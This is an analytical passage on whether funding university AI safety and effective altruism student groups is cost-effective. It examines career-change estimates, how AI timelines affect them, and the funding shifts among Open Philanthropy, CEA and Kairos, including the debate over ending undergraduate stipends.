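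A separate estimate by 80,000 Hours from the same period is similar. It valued its new large plan changes of 2017 at about $110,000 each on average, after allowing for the chance that people would have changed anyway or would drop out. One person accounted for $20 million of its all-time total of $55.8 million. If careers really differ that much, a group's average cost per career change is a poor guide to whether the group was worth funding, because that could depend on a single member over twenty years.

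### Careers that take years to begin

All these prices assume that a career which starts in a few years is still worth having. Suppose instead that human research stops mattering after some date, because AI systems do it better or the important decisions are over. A new member who needs three years to become useful then contributes only from year three until that date. In the middle case, 1.5 people a year enter who otherwise wouldn't have, and 3.5 people start in year three instead of year four:

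| Human research matters for | Years from added careers | Years from speed-ups | Cost per year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 30 | 3.5 | $9,000 |
| 10 years | 10.5 | 3.5 | $21,000 |
| 5 years | 3 | 3.5 | $46,000 |
| 3 years | 0 | 0 | no work gained |

Across the table, the share of the benefit that comes from speed-ups rises from a tenth to more than half. A group that mostly speeds up people who would have entered the field anyway looks like poor value in the first row and fairly good value in the third. The cost per year excludes the researcher's pay, so in the third row a funder who also had to supply the $80,000 grant would spend $126,000 for each extra year of work, compared with $80,000 for a year from someone already in the field. However, the table counts every year equally, and a year of work shortly before the most important decisions could be worth several ordinary ones.

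Forecasts differ enough to span most of these rows. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written in early 2025 for people who run such groups, cites two well-known forecasters. In late 2023, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the automation of nearly all remote work was 13 years away, though by January 2025 she was seeing some kinds of progress happen almost twice as fast as she had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was 2027. A student who joined a group when the essay appeared and needed three years to prepare would have had about eight useful years on Cotra's older forecast and none on Kokotajlo's.

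CAIS's modellers used a 20 per cent discount rate because of a milder version of this worry. They argued that new research topics tend to grow exponentially, so early work has more influence on them, and they thought 30 per cent was also plausible. Others argue for a low or even negative rate, because the most useful safety research may require AI systems that don't exist yet. In CAIS's model, the student group is the best of the four programmes at a very high discount rate and ties for last at a very low one. It does well at high rates because some of its members are doctoral students, who will produce research sooner than undergraduates or high-school students.

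*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* therefore advises organisers to focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could be useful within two or three years. It suggests steering technical students who would take longer towards AI policy, where there is less to learn first. It also recommends keeping groups running in case the forecasts are wrong, since finding a successor is much easier than restarting a group that has closed. One commenter doubted the emphasis on graduate students, arguing that people with little experience have often produced some of the best work in AI safety and that undergraduates would often be the better choice over two years.

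The organisers' own time also matters more when timelines are short. According to the essay, the most impactful careers to come out of AI safety groups have often been those of the organisers, who should not give up full-time research to do more organising. Another commenter regretted much of the time they spent founding a club at university, having since achieved far more through direct work. If two capable organisers each delay their own research by a year, the loss is negligible compared with the 33.5 years of work in the first row of the table. With five years left, those two years cancel almost a third of the group's total gain.

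## What funders concluded and how they acted

No funder seems to have published its own price for a career change, so outsiders have to rely on what funders wrote and what they kept funding. In early 2022, Claire Zabel reported in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that most of her team's grantees appeared to be recruiting promising people for longtermist work "at a good rate". She was describing the team's grantees as a whole, including 80,000 Hours, and did not assess student groups separately.

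Her evidence came partly from the 2020 survey and partly from analysis that Open Philanthropy has not released. Enough people doing work her advisers thought promising had said that the funded projects helped them significantly, even without being prompted with a project's name. She did not put a number on "a good rate", which could mean one entrant per $50,000 or one per $500,000.

Zabel concluded that her team should spend less time evaluating grants. She thought that most of what it wanted to fund would meet its standard anyway, and that it learned much less from the fifth review of a grantee than from the first. She also thought she had probably been wrong to ask grantees for so much information for so long. This was a reasonable use of a busy grantmaker's time, but it meant that Open Philanthropy was choosing to evaluate less just as it opened its main programme for university groups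 in mid-2022.

The team had committed about $17 million to all its movement-building work in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, and had already committed more than $65 million for 2022. Zabel warned against treating these sums as a measure of impact. Even among grants that met the standard, she thought the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth.

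She also made a testable prediction. New projects were starting much faster than before, and she said that if the community showed no early signs of faster growth within a year or two, she would become "a lot more pessimistic" about much of her team's work. That November, the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX damaged the movement for reasons that had little to do with student groups, which spoiled the test. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have said publicly how it interpreted the result.

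### From two funders to one

Until the summer of 2022, university groups could also apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the effective altruism community. The fund then stopped accepting applications from most of these groups and referred them to Open Philanthropy's new programme, the University Organizer Fellowship, because it was short of staff. Its managers also agreed with Bergal that student organisers have an outsized effect on the movement's culture, and thought such groups needed a funder with time to think about strategy.

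The fund had been approving just under 85 per cent of university groups, compared with about 68 per cent at Open Philanthropy, though the two may not have been judging similar applicants. The fund's managers thought a stricter standard was probably right, but admitted that they were partly deferring to Open Philanthropy because they had done little strategic thinking of their own about groups. They also warned that having one funder make more of the decisions would make errors more correlated.

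None of these reasons concerns how many careers the groups had produced. The refusals could have helped to answer that question, because a third of Open Philanthropy's applicants received no money from it and could be compared with similar groups that did. If the refused groups later did as well, the grants were adding little, but nobody has published that comparison.

### The end of undergraduate stipends

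The fellowship funded groups' expenses, full-time organisers, and stipends for part-time student organisers. By late 2024, the stipends for undergraduates in the United States were typically equivalent to $21 to $27 an hour.

That December, Rose (2024) announced two changes in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, both to take effect at the end of the year. Effective altruism groups would have to apply to CEA, which had run a similar programme before 2022, and undergraduates could no longer apply for stipends, whatever their group's subject. Open Philanthropy would still pay AI safety groups' expenses and the salaries of non-students who organised for them full-time. The first version of the announcement also ended stipends for graduate students. In January 2025 Rose called that an oversight and restored them, because paying graduate students is less unusual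 and their time is probably worth more.

The first change was mostly administrative. Funding groups well takes a lot of work, and Open Philanthropy wanted to hand off its small-grants programmes where possible. CEA already mentored organisers and ran retreats for them, so it knew much more about individual groups. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the programme but would never be an excellent one.

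Rose found the second decision hard. Open Philanthropy had surveyed organisers it funded and learned that stipends, on average, made a substantive though "not enormous" difference to their motivation, their hours and how effective they felt. Some could not have organised at all without the money. But organisers also reported that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or said they avoided mentioning the stipends for fear of that reaction. Student groups in other fields rarely pay undergraduates.

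Rose published no figures from these surveys. The positive answers are somewhat less reliable because a funder was asking people whether its own money had helped them. The complaints are easier to believe, since organisers had nothing to gain by telling their funder that its stipends embarrassed them. The survey results Rose described concern the organisers' work and reputation and don't show how many members changed career.

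Rose made up her mind because of "weirdness points", the idea that people have limited patience for strange ideas. A student already trying to explain why AI might cause a catastrophe would do better if she didn't also have to explain why somebody pays her to run the club.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, thought dropping the stipends was a mistake. He argued in the comments that if stipends are cost-effective, dropping them to look frugal wastes money. He also thought organisers would have a worse explanation to give. Instead of saying that the stipend was good value, they would have to say that paying them made sense by the club's own principles but the funder had given in because people found it odd. He expected the decision to lose more respect in the long run than the stipends had, because people respect consistency.

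Zach Stein-Perlman replied that this was circular, because Open Philanthropy would be betraying its principles only if it believed the change did less good overall. Once it had counted the effect on reputation, it evidently believed the change did more good. Habryka answered that this reasoning could excuse almost anything. He also thought that assuming newcomers can't understand cost-effectiveness was a bad way to start a relationship with them, when the club's purpose is to teach them about it.

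Another commenter, David T, doubted the premise, arguing that paid organisers may do more work than volunteers without being better value, and that stipends could undercut a group whose main job is to appeal to students' altruism. As an invented example of the first point, an organiser who would work seven hours a week unpaid might work ten for $24 an hour. The funder then pays $240 a week for three extra hours, or $80 each. If she would otherwise not have organised at all, all ten hours are extra and each costs $24.

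Habryka's best evidence was that Open Philanthropy's staff had once told him that university groups beat most of their other grants by a substantial margin. That is a striking thing for a funder to believe, but it applies to groups in general, and the argument was about what a stipend adds to a group that already exists. (One commenter suggested reading his objection in light of a wider conflict between Lightcone and Good Ventures, which seemed to have stopped funding Lightcone. That may explain the tone, but it doesn't bear on the argument.)

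The disagreement about principles could go on for a long time, but the practical question is fairly narrow. Suppose stipends buy enough extra work to bring in 25 per cent more new members. Leaving the money itself aside, they do net harm only if they put off more than a fifth of those who would otherwise have joined:

1.25 × (1 − 0.20) = 1

"Mildly to moderately negative" perceptions don't sound like enough to drive away one student in five. But "not enormous" may mean much less than 25 per cent more work, and the students most bothered by the payments might have been especially good recruits. Open Philanthropy surveyed organisers, who can't easily count the people who stayed away.

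Some organisers worried more about who would be able to run groups. When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced that it would not offer part-time stipends for the time being, one organiser commented that a grant had been the most important thing that allowed her to start her group, which she ran alone. Another commenter cited surveys in which 56 per cent of full-time undergraduates in the UK and 43 per cent of full-time students in the US had paid work, and students who need a job can't easily add ten unpaid hours a week. CEA took the concern seriously but didn't yet know how many organisers it affected. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have adopted a suggestion to keep stipends for students with financial need.

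Open Philanthropy expected to make few or no student stipend grants running past the summer of 2025, though graduate students at AI safety groups could still get them. This created a rare chance to estimate the stipends' effect. Researchers could compare how groups led by undergraduates fared before and after that summer, then subtract the change over the same period at groups led by graduate students. No such comparison seems to have appeared.

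### CEA's evaluations

Open Philanthropy said that neither change reflected a lower opinion of student groups, so the end of stipends isn't evidence that the groups had failed. Rose wrote that organising "really moves the needle" on how many graduates take jobs with altruistic impact, citing older data and "more recent impact evaluation work", but didn't publish the figures.

Still, CEA inherited a modest programme. The previous summer, it had taken over funding for the two full-time organisers at effective altruism groups. A few years earlier, it had been recruiting for such jobs in the hope of getting strong results at a dozen campuses. CEA offered set amounts for particular expenses, such as snacks, banners and retreats, whereas Open Philanthropy's grants had been flexible.

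In the first term of its pilot at ten selective universities, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported an average of 32 applications per group to introductory fellowships in autumn 2024, up from 14 a year earlier, though it noted that it lacked full baseline data. Two of the groups had received no applications the year before. If both reached the average, they account for 64 of the roughly 180 extra applications, or more than a third. Restarting a dormant group is an achievement, but it is different from doubling applications to an active one. There is also no comparison with groups outside the pilot, which may have been recovering from the same bad year after FTX collapsed.

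CEA's other evaluations also stop well short of careers:

- Its review of the starter programme for new groups concluded that CEA had been right to expand quickly, although it had struggled with capacity and the separate programme had confused organisers.
- Its mentoring scheme advertises more than 600 organisers in 43 countries and an average rating for mentors of 9.4 out of 10, on a page by the Centre for Effective Altruism.
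- Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, report that 25 per cent more people engaged with CEA's programmes in 2025. That total covers more than student groups.

CEA has also cut programmes without showing comparative results. Its Uni Groups Team said in *Uni Groups Team's quick takes* that it would skip a retreat for organisers and a summer internship to concentrate on mentoring and other direct help. It called both programmes relatively valuable, but thought they fitted less well with its plans. A small team has to make choices like this, so they are weak evidence about which kind of support leads to careers.

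### Kairos and the AI safety groups

AI safety groups stayed with Open Philanthropy for another seven months. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and passed most of these groups to Kairos, again saying its view of their value had not changed. It thought organisers did better with more active support than it had been able to give. Through *University Group Funding*, Coefficient Giving still invites applications from organisations whose full-time staff run programmes for students.

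Kairos kept the standard for funding and the amounts about the same. Its Pathfinder Fellowship gives a group $500 to start, then pays for a budget that the organisers draft with a mentor. Organisers spend the money using a card with a limit. Selected graduate students can get stipends.

The budget has since grown. In a hiring notice from its second year, Kairos reported over $1.4 million in grants to groups. By September 2026 it was advertising for someone to lead this work, and the advert, *Head of Groups*, gives the funding as $9.5 million over the next two years. Both adverts describe a network that has grown from a few dozen groups to "nearly 100", so either the number of groups barely changed between the two or Kairos reused the phrase. Not every group takes part in the fellowship each term. Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale* counts 65 fellows at 51 universities in autumn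 2025.

Spread evenly over 100 groups, the new money comes to

$9.5 million ÷ 2 years ÷ 100 groups = $47,500 per group per year.

This is far below the $350,000 that CAIS's modellers assumed for a top group, though Kairos can give strong groups more, and some of the money may go on staff and workshops. If an additional career is worth $150,000, the rough figure from Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, the network would have to add about 32 careers a year to cover the grants, or roughly one per group every three years. That seems achievable, at least before counting volunteers' time, but Kairos has not published data showing whether groups achieve it.

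Kairos has published one figure on careers. When it announced a $50 million commitment from Coefficient Giving over two years, it reported that about 80 people had gone on to full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes (Kairos, 2026). Like BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 course, the search was systematic. An AI agent looked for everyone in the programme records, and staff then checked each match and judged whether the employer was mission-aligned. Kairos calls the total conservative.

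The 80 come from all of Kairos's programmes, with no separate number for university groups. Many probably came through SPAR, which takes hundreds of people a round. The figure can be too low for the groups' members, because Pathfinder's participants are organisers and the search would miss an ordinary member who took a group's reading course and went straight to a job without joining a Kairos programme. It can be too high for organisers, because the search would credit Kairos with an organiser who had already decided on an AI safety career before starting a club.

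Kairos believes it was the "primary mediator" for a very large fraction of the 80. It bases this on surveys before and after its programmes, its focus on beginners, and how many of the 80 had dealt only with Kairos on their way into the field. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because some of those people may not have needed another programme and could have entered AI safety regardless. In the footnote explaining its method, Kairos is more cautious than in the main text and acknowledges that it is harder to be sure what these people would otherwise have done.

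Public interest in AI also makes a group's effect on careers harder to estimate. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months in 2026, and many applicants said that recent events involving AI had prompted them to apply. A campus group now has more interested students to work with, but more of them would have found the field without it.

Kairos initially expected the most promising people it supported to need one to three years to have an impact, and it considered moving away from beginners altogether. It now expects five to nine months, because students feel more urgency and some drop out of university to start work. This estimate covers only people Kairos had already identified as the most promising, perhaps the top 30 per cent of Pathfinder's participants, all of whom were already organisers. If the estimate held for members in general, groups would look far better under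 short timelines than they did in the previous section's calculations.

Pathfinder's website gives testimonials rather than outcomes. In one, an organiser at a Brazilian university guesses that without the programme their group would not have existed, or would have been about a fifth as impactful. One reader of the Kairos announcement warned against scaling too quickly and suspected that Kairos was overestimating how clear its criteria for success were in so many new areas. Another worried that people Kairos trained might help AI companies move faster. An organiser who knows its programmes replied that Kairos screens applicants, though imperfectly, for whether they care about making AI go well.

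### Several funders, one source of money

Only Open Philanthropy's staff have the respondents' names, the weights given to their careers and the particular groups they credited. The staff also read hundreds of life stories and have met many of the people. When they say year after year that student groups are unusually valuable, that is stronger evidence than the same claim from an organiser asking for a grant.

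Funders are assessing their own work, and some of their spending reflects how much money they had. Zabel explained in 2022 that as longtermist funding grew, opportunities that looked less cost-effective were more likely to meet the standard for funding. A funder can therefore triple its grants without seeing better results. She also worried about being drawn towards projects with impressive numbers, even though, on reflection, she slightly favoured close work with a few exceptional people. Applications per group and organisers per country are examples of such numbers.

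The other bodies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they aren't independent. The EA Infrastructure Fund partly deferred to Open Philanthropy. According to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF, 2024)*, Open Philanthropy gave CEA's groups team £240,000 in September 2024. Three months later, the team took over the effective altruism groups. Coefficient Giving funds Kairos, and Bergal helped shape Kairos's strategy.

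Kairos in turn funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which justifies starting new groups by citing the 2023 survey in which university groups were the most common influence on careers. Kairos's funder ran that survey partly to evaluate its own grants, so the same answers from 329 people are used to support the work of the funder, Kairos and the initiative. The initiative's 36 priority universities include Duke and Johns Hopkins, but also Michigan State, Howard and several small liberal arts colleges, a much broader range than the four universities that dominated the 2020 results.

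Coefficient Giving's $50 million is more persuasive than the statements. It is one of the funder's largest commitments yet to bringing people into AI safety, and Coefficient Giving made it after handing both kinds of group to other organisations by mid-2025, when it could have let its support shrink without embarrassment. This suggests that the staff with the unpublished data believe in this work. It is less clear how much they believe in student groups in particular. If the $9.5 million for groups comes out of the $50 million, it makes up only 19 per cent, and Kairos now considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already encountered AI safety to work on it full-time.
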